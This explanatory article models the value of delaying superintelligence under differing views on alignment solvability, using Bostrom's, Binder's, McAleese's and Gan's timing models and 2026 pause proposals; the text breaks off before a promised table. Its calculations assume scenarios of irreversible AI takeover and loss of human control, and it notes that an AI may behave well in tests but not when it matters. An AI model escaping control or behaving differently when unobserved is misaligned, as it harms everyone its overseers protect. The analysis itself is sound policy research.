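# The value of delaying advanced AI under differing beliefs about whether alignment is solvable

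## What is being delayed, and three beliefs about alignment

The value of delaying advanced AI depends on what people can do with the extra time, so the same ten-year delay can be worth a great deal, nothing, or less than nothing. If advanced AI built today would probably end in disaster, and ten more years of research would make disaster unlikely, the delay is worth a great deal. If the danger would be just as great after ten years, the delay does more harm than good, because people go a decade without the medicines and wealth the technology might have brought, some of them die as a result, and the survivors still face the same danger. Somewhere between these cases, the research reduces the danger just enough to make up for the wait, and the delay has no net value.

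*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. That last condition is mostly what makes alignment difficult, because developers can correct a system whose work they can check. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *Launch* is when someone deploys a superintelligence, and the *risk at launch* is the probability that launching on a given date leads to irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction. Simple models of delay treat launch as one event on one date. Real development is more gradual (companies run a new model internally before they release it), but the simplification makes it possible to ask how the risk changes with the launch date.

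The question became practical in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, and on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next large training run until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

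### What stops, what continues, and what ends it

A *delay* is any measure that makes launch later than it would otherwise be. The length of the measure can differ greatly from the length of the delay it causes. Anthropic, for example, has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved the start from November to January, a gap of at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research and development continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he adds that his model probably understates the effect a little.

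Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a group that wants a much longer pause, and the estimate for the waiting period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. It is still plausible that a waiting period would have the larger effect, because it directly restricts research that postponing one training run would leave almost untouched.

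A proposal for delay has to specify which of training, deployment, research and chip production it would stop. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It counts a system as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developers expect it to be more capable. Today's leading systems are far above that threshold. PauseAI also expects training to become cheaper until it no longer needs a large data centre, so it would consider limits on publishing new algorithms and on improving chips.

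What continues during a delay matters as much as what stops, because time by itself makes nothing safer. A measure that also stopped safety research would postpone the danger without reducing it. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, goes further and builds its version of pacing around what continues. It would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, protective measures for society, or wider use of existing AI. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The scheme can still be a delay, because delay is measured against what would otherwise have happened, not against the present pace.

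A proposal must also specify whom it binds. Anthropic's postponement binds only Anthropic, while PauseAI wants a treaty signed by every UN member state. Agreements among the companies of one country fall between these, but they last only as long as that country can tolerate its rivals catching up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

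Finally, something has to end the delay, or nothing does. The main kinds of delay differ chiefly on this point:

- In a *slowdown*, the work goes on at a lower rate. Amodei has this in mind when he writes about pacing, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes from halting training or technical progress.
- A *fixed pause* stops specified work until a date set in advance.
- A *pause with a release condition* stops the work until some stated condition holds, for example that developers can show a system to be safe.
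- A *prohibition* stops the work with no end built in, and lasts until whoever imposed it repeals it.

Actual proposals do not always fit into one class. Anthropic's postponement has a date, but the company says it will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, puts the condition at the beginning, so that a developer pauses certain research and development whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gathered over 50,000 signatures for what it calls a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the newsletter issue *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*. But under the proposal's text, the ban is "not lifted before" certain conditions hold, which makes it a pause with a release condition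 by the definitions above.

If no one can ever satisfy the condition for ending a pause, the pause is effectively a prohibition, whatever it is called. PauseAI openly accepts this, stating that alignment may be unsolvable and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. A fixed pause has the opposite weakness, because it ends on its date whether or not the alignment work is finished.

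### Three curves of risk

The beliefs that divide people about delay are easiest to compare as curves on a graph, with the launch date on the horizontal axis and the risk at launch on the vertical axis. R(t) is the risk if launch comes t years from now, so R(0) is the risk of launching today. Each curve shows the risk if safety research continues in the meantime, and leaves out the other things a delay can change, such as who launches and with what hardware.

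**Research lowers the risk.** On this belief, R(t) falls each year as work on present methods accumulates, though it need not reach zero. The value of waiting depends on how steeply it falls, and people who share the belief disagree widely about that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not think the field is only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping in the research. Both expect the risk to fall, but Lifland expects it to fall much more slowly, so he wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, while Amodei wants it slowed.

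Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a good argument that the risk isn't fixed, but it doesn't show how far careful development can reduce it. The commentator thezvi makes roughly the same complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful operation will bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers superintelligence a different problem.

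**Only another route lowers the risk.** Under this belief, R(t) stays high, however much work goes into present methods, until someone completes an *alternative route*, meaning a way to reach safe advanced AI other than improving those methods, such as first enhancing human intelligence or building AI with provable guarantees. If the route takes T years, R(t) stays flat until year T and then drops. A ten-year delay therefore provides almost all of the possible safety benefit if T is nine and none if T is thirty. It also provides none if the ten years go entirely into present methods, because the alternative route is then no closer to completion.

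Some criticism of the July statement rests on a similar doubt. The signatories wanted the option of buying time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments thezvi reproduces, replied that human security measures would be futile once machines began to improve themselves in earnest, and asked how oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, a delay that produces only more security and oversight does not move the plateau.

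**Nothing lowers the risk.** R(t) equals R(0) for every t. One might hold this because no design for an aligned superintelligence exists, or because alignment is possible but does not remove the danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, recently raised the second possibility. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises the reasoning, even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. OpenAI does not hold that the risk is fixed, since it would let systems cross successive thresholds once safeguards are in place. But if people's understanding can never keep up, alignment research cannot remove that part of the risk.

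If the risk curve is flat, so that waiting makes launch no safer, the right delay depends on how high the risk is. Soares describes experts as disagreeing about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. If the risk stays in the low range, launching in ten years is as dangerous as launching now. Those who think the gamble worth taking then generally have no reason to wait, because people would die in the meantime and launch would be no safer. If the risk stays close to certainty, the right delay is as long as possible, because launch would almost certainly destroy civilisation and each year without it is another year that people get to live.

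The belief that alignment cannot be solved therefore doesn't settle whether to delay AI. It is an argument for going ahead, or at least against waiting, if the risk is moderate, and for a permanent ban if the risk is extreme. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that safe AI is possible, and says his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That commitment makes sense if the unsolvable risk is large, but it doesn't follow from unsolvability alone.

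### What "solvable" means

People who call alignment solvable or unsolvable may be making any of several claims. The weakest is that it is solvable *in principle*, meaning that some design for a safe superintelligence exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it. A stronger claim is that we can find it *before launch*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, accepts the weaker claim and denies the stronger one. He has said that a textbook from the future might contain a simple solution that works, but he thinks we will not find it in time because simple ideas can take decades to arrive. His example is the move from sigmoid functions to ReLUs. Both are formulas for how an artificial neuron responds to its input, but ReLUs came later, even though they are simpler and usually work better.

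One reply to Yudkowsky is that such discoveries depend largely on luck and could come early. If the missing idea takes thirty years to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up at any moment until someone finds it, the chance of finding it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15%. A ten-year delay raises that to about 39%. His defenders answer that a clean solution will need several insights. If it needs two, each as hard to find as the first and sought independently, the chance of finding both within five years is about 2%, and the same delay raises it to about 15%. Success is less likely when two insights are needed, but the delay multiplies the chance of success by more than six, compared with about two and a half when only one is needed.

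Yudkowsky expects the risk to fall too late, which is different from believing that nothing lowers it. A long enough delay can give the risk time to fall. Among beliefs about whether alignment is solvable, only the belief that it is unsolvable even in principle gives a reason to think delay is pointless.

Even if researchers find a solution before launch, it may not lower the risk, because developers must also be able to verify it and be willing to adopt it. Verification is already a problem. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July statement as Xerxes wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." If that remains true, a method that works and one that only appears to work will look the same when someone has to decide whether to launch. Requiring proof of safety before release would then block AIs built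 with either method, while a fixed pause would allow either to launch once it ended.

Whether an alignment method is used depends on who launches first. A careful laboratory may have a sound method that delays its launch by six months, while a rival three months behind skips the method and launches first. R(t) is the risk of the launch that actually happens, so it stays high in this case even though alignment has been solved in the ordinary sense. "Pacing the Frontier" describes this kind of pressure, stating that each company and each country faces intense competition not to slow down alone.

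## How the value of waiting is calculated

The risk curves show what a delay could gain, but whether it is worthwhile also depends on what would be lost by waiting. The simplest models count only the harm that other dangers could do in the meantime. People die of old age and disease, and civilisation might destroy itself in a war. A superintelligence that worked as intended could remove many of these dangers, so each year of delay prolongs people's exposure to them. The best launch date is when the benefit of another year of safety research no longer exceeds the harm expected from another year of exposure.

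### State risk and step risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* grows with the time spent in a situation. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is about twice as great over two centuries as over one. A *step risk* comes with an advance, however fast or slow the advance is. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because the danger is concentrated around its creation. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence exists and can prevent other catastrophes.

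A delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but state risk accumulates while they work. The *background hazard* is the yearly chance of death, or of a civilisational catastrophe, from causes that a successful launch would remove.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off. In Binder's model, the chance of a good future is the chance that humanity survives until launch multiplied by the chance that the launch then succeeds. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch rises proportionally more each year than the background hazard lowers the chance of survival.

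Suppose the risk at launch is 50% today and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, so it's worth waiting unless the chance of some other catastrophe that year is above about 9%. Thirty years later, research still removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but that risk is only about 2%. Another year raises the chance of success from 97.9% to 98.1%, a proportional gain of about 0.2%, so a 0.3% chance of some other catastrophe that year is enough to make waiting a mistake.

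### The best wait for people alive today

Bostrom's paper applies the same reasoning to individuals. It uses the *existing-people standard*, which judges a delay only by its effect on people now alive. By this standard, a delay has a downside even if civilisation is perfectly safe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He represents this as a constant hazard of death, m₀, of 1/40 a year. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's mortality at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That gives a hazard, m₁, of 1/1,400 a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average. In the model, a failed launch kills everyone immediately.

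The risk at launch is p₀ today, and the *rate of safety progress*, g, is the fraction by which a year of work reduces it. A continuous version is easier to handle: R(t) = p₀·e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10%, r is about 0.105. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if launch comes after t years, is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − R(t)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

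To find the best date, consider postponing launch by one more year. The risk falls by about r × R(t), and everyone still alive gains that much more chance of living 1,400 years. But a fraction m₀ of them die during the year, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − R(t) at the same 1,400 years. The survivors also get one more year of ordinary life, which makes very little difference. The gains and losses balance when

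R(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

There is therefore a level of risk at which people should stop waiting, and it doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. The starting risk matters only because it determines how long the risk takes to fall that far. Solving for the time gives Bostrom's formula for the best wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already at or below the stopping level, so the best wait is zero. If the research goes as expected, repeating the calculation a year later will give a wait one year shorter.

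### The running example

The following numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the real risk. All three cases use the mortality figures above.

- In *case A*, research lowers the risk. It is 50% today and falls by 10% a year.
- In *case B*, only an alternative route lowers the risk. It is 95% until someone completes the route, 25 years from now, and 10% from then on.
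- In *case C*, the risk never falls, whatever its level.

In case A, launching at once gives each person a 50% chance of another 1,400 years, or 700 expected life-years. After a ten-year wait, 22% of the people now alive have died, but the risk from launching has fallen to 17%, and the average over everyone alive today, including those who died waiting, rises to 909. After 25 years the risk is below 4%, but almost half of today's people are dead and the average has fallen to 741. A wait of 28 years is no better than launching immediately.

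The best wait is 9.4 years, which gives about 910 life-years. At first, each year of waiting adds about 74 life-years per person by reducing risk and subtracts about 17 through deaths during that year. At 9.4 years, the gain and the loss are both close to 28.

Launching on the optimal date still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. The date is optimal despite this risk because the calculation assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. Getting the risk below 1% would take about 38 years, and more than 60% of the people whose interests the calculation counts would die before then.

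The best wait in case A is 9.4 years, but any wait between 7 and 12 years comes within about 1% of the best result. The best wait also hardly depends on how long people would live after a successful launch, as long as they would live for centuries. If they would never die, it is 9.1 years. If life expectancy after launch were 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 19.5 years, because a person who died waiting would have missed much less.

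The constant hazard before launch is a more serious problem. It implies that 2.5% of the population dies every year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. This lower rate is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people will die late in those 40 years. Using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in the stopping rule makes the best wait in case A about 20 years. That is too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the right answer must lie between 9.4 and 20 years. Bostrom's simplification therefore considerably overstates the harm of short delays.

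The stopping rule also works only if the risk falls smoothly. In case B it does not, so until the route was almost complete, someone who looked only one year ahead would see no safety gain from waiting. The only way to evaluate case B is to compare the possible dates directly.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour a short wait

Bostrom tabulates the best wait for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress. These are some of his results:

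| Safety progress per year | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

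The figure of 31.4 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress comes from the formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper's web version instead lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, which looks like a copying error.

In the column for a 50% risk, the longest wait is 9.6 years, when safety progress cuts the risk by about 7.6% a year. Faster or slower progress shortens it. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is down to about 1% after 1.7 years, and more waiting can remove little further risk. If it falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting reduces it from 50% to 49.5% while 2.5% of people die, so people now alive do better if AI is launched at once. Waiting makes sense only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year. On these assumptions, someone who thinks the risk is 50% should not want more than a decade of delay for the sake of people now alive, whatever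 steady rate of progress they expect.

At higher starting risks, slow progress can justify a much longer wait. When the risk is 95%, a person who dies waiting loses only a 5% chance of a long life, and even a small reduction in risk outweighs that loss. The longest wait in the 95% column is about 32 years, with progress of 0.6% a year.

Lifland expects safety progress to be slower than Amodei does and wants a longer delay. In the model, slower progress supports a longer delay only up to a point. With a 50% risk, the best wait rises from 3.9 years to 9.4 when the rate of progress falls from 50% to 10% a year, but at 1% a year it is best not to wait at all. Someone who wants a long delay because progress is very slow must therefore also believe that the risk is very high, or care about something other than the lifespans of people now alive.

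### Counting future generations

Under the existing-people standard, a 50% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a certainty that half of all people die. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. But there can be later generations only if some people survive, and many people care about that too.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today, which surprises him because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. Replying to similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this standard all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, but a simple version is easy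 to derive and gives a very different answer.

The *impersonal standard* judges a delay by its effect on all value, including that of future generations. If the future could be very long, what happens to people during the wait matters very little compared with whether civilisation survives it. Individual deaths then drop out of the calculation. The background hazard that remains is h, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation for good, and the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving until launch and then launching successfully:

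e^(−ht) × (1 − R(t))

Another year of waiting adds r × R(t) to the chance of success, and costs a fraction h of whatever chance there already is. The two are equal when

R(t) = h/(h + r)

This is Binder's condition applied to a risk that falls at a steady rate. It is also Bostrom's stopping rule with h in place of m₀ and no mortality after launch.

If h is 0.1% a year (again an illustrative figure), the stopping level in case A is a risk of about 0.9%, and the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4. The table shows what each standard measures at several launch dates in case A.

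| Launch after | Risk at launch | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance that civilisation survives and launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| 5 years | 30% | 875 | 70% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 | 81% |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 | 92% |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 561 | 95.4% |
| 60 years | 0.1% | 343 | 94.1% |

Waiting is better by both standards for about the first nine years. After that, every further gain in safety comes at the expense of people now alive. Launching after 38 years instead of 9.4 raises the chance of a good long-run outcome from 81% to about 95%, but the average person alive today loses about 350 expected years of life. Someone who gives weight to both standards will presumably want a date in between, but the model can't determine which date unless it is told how to weigh one standard against the other.

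The two standards differ most when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately under the existing-people standard and to wait about 170 years under the impersonal standard.

### How large the background hazard is

Under the impersonal standard, the best wait depends heavily on h. In case A, dividing h by ten lengthens the best wait by about 22 years. The best wait is about 17 years when h is 1% a year and about 59 years when h is 0.01% a year.

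McAleese tries to quantify both sides of the comparison. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. He reasons that the figure should be below the 90% or more he would expect with no alignment research, but above 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI over the whole century. He then guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years. He expects returns to diminish as researchers solve the easier problems, but thinks that having more researchers, working on systems closer to superintelligence, would roughly compensate.

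For the other dangers, McAleese uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. With natural pandemics included, the state risks total about 0.003% a year, which is about 300 times smaller than the yearly fall in AI risk. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

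Ord also estimates the risks this century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Most of this is step risk from new technologies, and an aligned superintelligence might help people get through those steps safely. If it came first, humanity would face the danger from AI alone, instead of several other dangers and then AI. McAleese considers this the strongest argument for speeding up, though he points out that an earlier launch leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies too, so that delaying AI does not leave humanity to face them without its help.

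A risk of 8% spread evenly over a century is about 0.08% a year, so the running example's 0.1% is the right order of magnitude if Ord's numbers are correct. Spreading the risk evenly is crude, because a delay adds step risk only if it causes some dangerous technology to arrive before superintelligence instead of after it. Ord's 10% for AI also assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, so it understates the danger of launching before that effort has been made. The similarity between 8% and 10% is therefore weak evidence that speeding up and slowing down are equally risky.

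McAleese's figures also show how much the choice of standard matters. His risk falls by the same number of points each year, so the gain from waiting shrinks only slowly, and waiting the full 50 years is best under the impersonal standard even if h is 0.1%. With the same initial risk and research, but with Bostrom's mortality figures, launching at once is best under the existing-people standard. Reducing the risk by one point adds 14 life-years per person, while deaths during the first year of waiting take away 17.5.

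Both standards treat the background hazard as constant, but it may change. Bostrom thinks that AI systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. If that doubled the yearly hazard of death to 1 in 20, the best wait for existing people in case A would fall from 9.4 years to 4.3. Effective anti-ageing treatments would lengthen the best wait, since people would be more likely to live to the end of it.

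### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that somebody could launch a superintelligence today. If nobody can, part of the wait happens anyway. In case A, if the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year in the meantime, the best deliberate delay is about 4.4 years. Bostrom covers situations where nobody can launch yet in later models, which let the speed of safety progress change once a deployable system exists. Other versions of his model discount the future or assume a higher quality of life after launch.

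The formula also treats launch as a single event with two outcomes. Bostrom expects the same considerations to apply when companies deploy systems gradually, and they probably do, but a gradual launch may let people notice trouble and stop, which would make a given starting risk less alarming. The formula counts every failure as death, but outcomes can be worse than that. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a near miss at alignment might leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If such outcomes are likely, the formula understates the benefit of waiting.

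The calculation also has only one decision-maker, who picks the launch date and keeps to it. Bostrom stresses that nobody has full control over the timing in reality, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. A less careful rival can launch first, and even a single authority might not launch on the chosen date. Bostrom compares this second problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He adds that those in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and that by the chosen date they may have been replaced by a new group with its own reasons for delay.

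The last assumption is that the decision-maker knows the risk and how fast it will fall, but nobody knows either. If someone expects 10% progress a year and waits 9.4 years, but the true rate is 1%, the result is about 612 expected life-years per person, compared with 700 from launching at once. Bostrom's model with safety tests relaxes part of this assumption by letting the decision-maker learn about the risk along the way, so there is no best launch date to calculate in advance. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them.

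## If research time can solve alignment

In case A of the running example, each year of research on present methods lowers the risk at launch. The right length for a delay then depends on how much each month of research lowers that risk.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises Amodei's September case for gaining an extra year or two, which developers could use for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Amodei also believes current models help safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier. If so, a year of delay now is worth more than it would have been in 2020.

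But research can become much more productive and still reduce risk slowly. In case A the risk falls by 10% a year, so two more years take it from 50% to 40.5%. By the calculation in the previous section, that reduction is well worth a two-year wait, but the launch would still have about a 40% chance of failing. Research would have to reduce risk several times faster than in case A to make launch reasonably safe within a year or two.

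### How months become safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company during what forecasters call takeoff, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control.

The company divides its growing supply of computing power, or *compute*, among three uses: capability research, which produces stronger models; safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm; and running existing models for customers. Giving more compute to safety therefore slows capability research or reduces service to customers.

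Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. It rises faster when more compute goes into capability research and as the company's own models become better researchers. Safety research builds knowledge, S. Some of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The rest increases with the share of compute that goes to safety research, with diminishing returns.

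Capability and knowledge together determine the *hazard*, λ, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here v is the speed at which capability rises. The term h(F) is a state risk, the danger of operating a model of capability F for another month. The term k(F) × v is a step risk, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard of every later model. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

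In this section, state risk comes from AI that is already running, rather than from old age, disease, war and other dangers outside AI, as in the previous section. A company that pauses training takes no new steps, but its current model can still cause a catastrophe. By itself, a slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk without changing the total step risk. In this model, slowing down makes people safer only if the company learns enough in the extra time to outweigh the added state risk.

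Suppose the company pauses for a month and afterwards follows the path it would have followed anyway. Let m be the knowledge it gains during the month, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. The knowledge removes about a fraction m of the hazard ahead, so the month is worth taking when

m × A > w

This is the same comparison as in the simple timing models, with the danger from existing AI in place of the background hazard. At the start of takeoff in Gan's numerical scenario, the benefit of a pause (m × A) is about 0.119 and the harm (w) is about 0.002, so the benefit is some fifty times larger. The advantage shrinks as capability rises, and from month 15.9 of an 18-month takeoff, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and there is little future hazard left for new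 knowledge to reduce.

### A scenario built from judgments

Gan's numbers come largely from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The group supposes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also supposes that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

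Gan works out how productive safety research must be for regulation to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research receiving its usual 5% of compute. Each month of research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which compounds to 64% a year. Gan calls this the fitted productivity. It is derived from two guesses and an assumption about the pause, and nobody has measured the real figure.

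If research worked at the fitted rate in case A, the 50% risk would fall to about 22% after one year and 8% after two, instead of 45% and 40.5%. A year or two could then accomplish most of what Amodei hopes for. Most of the disagreement about his proposal could therefore be about how quickly research reduces risk.

In the scenario, compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company puts 50% of it into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Research accelerates so much that capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, which carry about three quarters of the danger.

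Gan then asks whether a government could make two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the hazard, set at 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The second is a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline stands in for the lead over a rival. Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on how fast safety research works:

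1. Without safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve it about 5.8 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay.
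4. If productivity is less than 17.2/30 of the fitted value, or about 0.57, there isn't enough time. No rule can then keep both promises.

This threshold is generous because it assumes the company spends all its compute on safety throughout, leaving none for developing the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy and finds one that uses the growth in compute. The company spends 12 months on safety research alone, with capability frozen, and then follows its original development path a year late.

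A company that starts late has more compute, so it can do the same research with a smaller share of the total. If K(t) is the compute available at time t, G its growth rate, x₀ the usual share for capability research and τ the length of the late start, then at every stage u of the original path

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Gan calls this the replay identity. In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so an eighth of the company's compute after the wait equals half of its compute before. The company reaches each stage exactly 12 months late and can keep the other seven eighths on safety research throughout.

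This policy keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a policy nor rule one out. The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted productivity. At full speed, the risk is 75% at the fitted productivity, and Gan's equations give nearly 90% at 0.69 if models are just as dangerous.

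Customers get nothing until takeoff ends at month 30. They lose all the service value of the first two years and 13% of the value over five years, counting both the quantity and the quality of what the models provide. Better evidence about research productivity would reduce how much customers lose when the promises are kept. If a government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could shorten the learning phase to 7.5 months and leave 39% of compute for customers during development. The five-year loss would then be 4.1%, with an 8% risk if productivity was exactly the fitted value.

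Some of these results depend less on the initial guesses than others. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall only slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but the five-year loss from learning first rises from 13% to 43%. The thresholds don't change if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%. However, Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so the government is promising more, which makes this result less reassuring.

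The ceiling is also weak protection on its own. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a total risk of about 77%. The policy of learning first is much safer because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom expects the most useful research to come late. Before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once an AGI system is ready, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

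His multiphase model represents this with a changing rate of safety progress. Once AGI is possible, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and at 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, which would take more than six years at case A's steady 10%.

The table gives Bostrom's best pause, counted from the moment AGI becomes possible. In these scenarios, safety progress is 5% a year both before that moment and in the five years after the burst.

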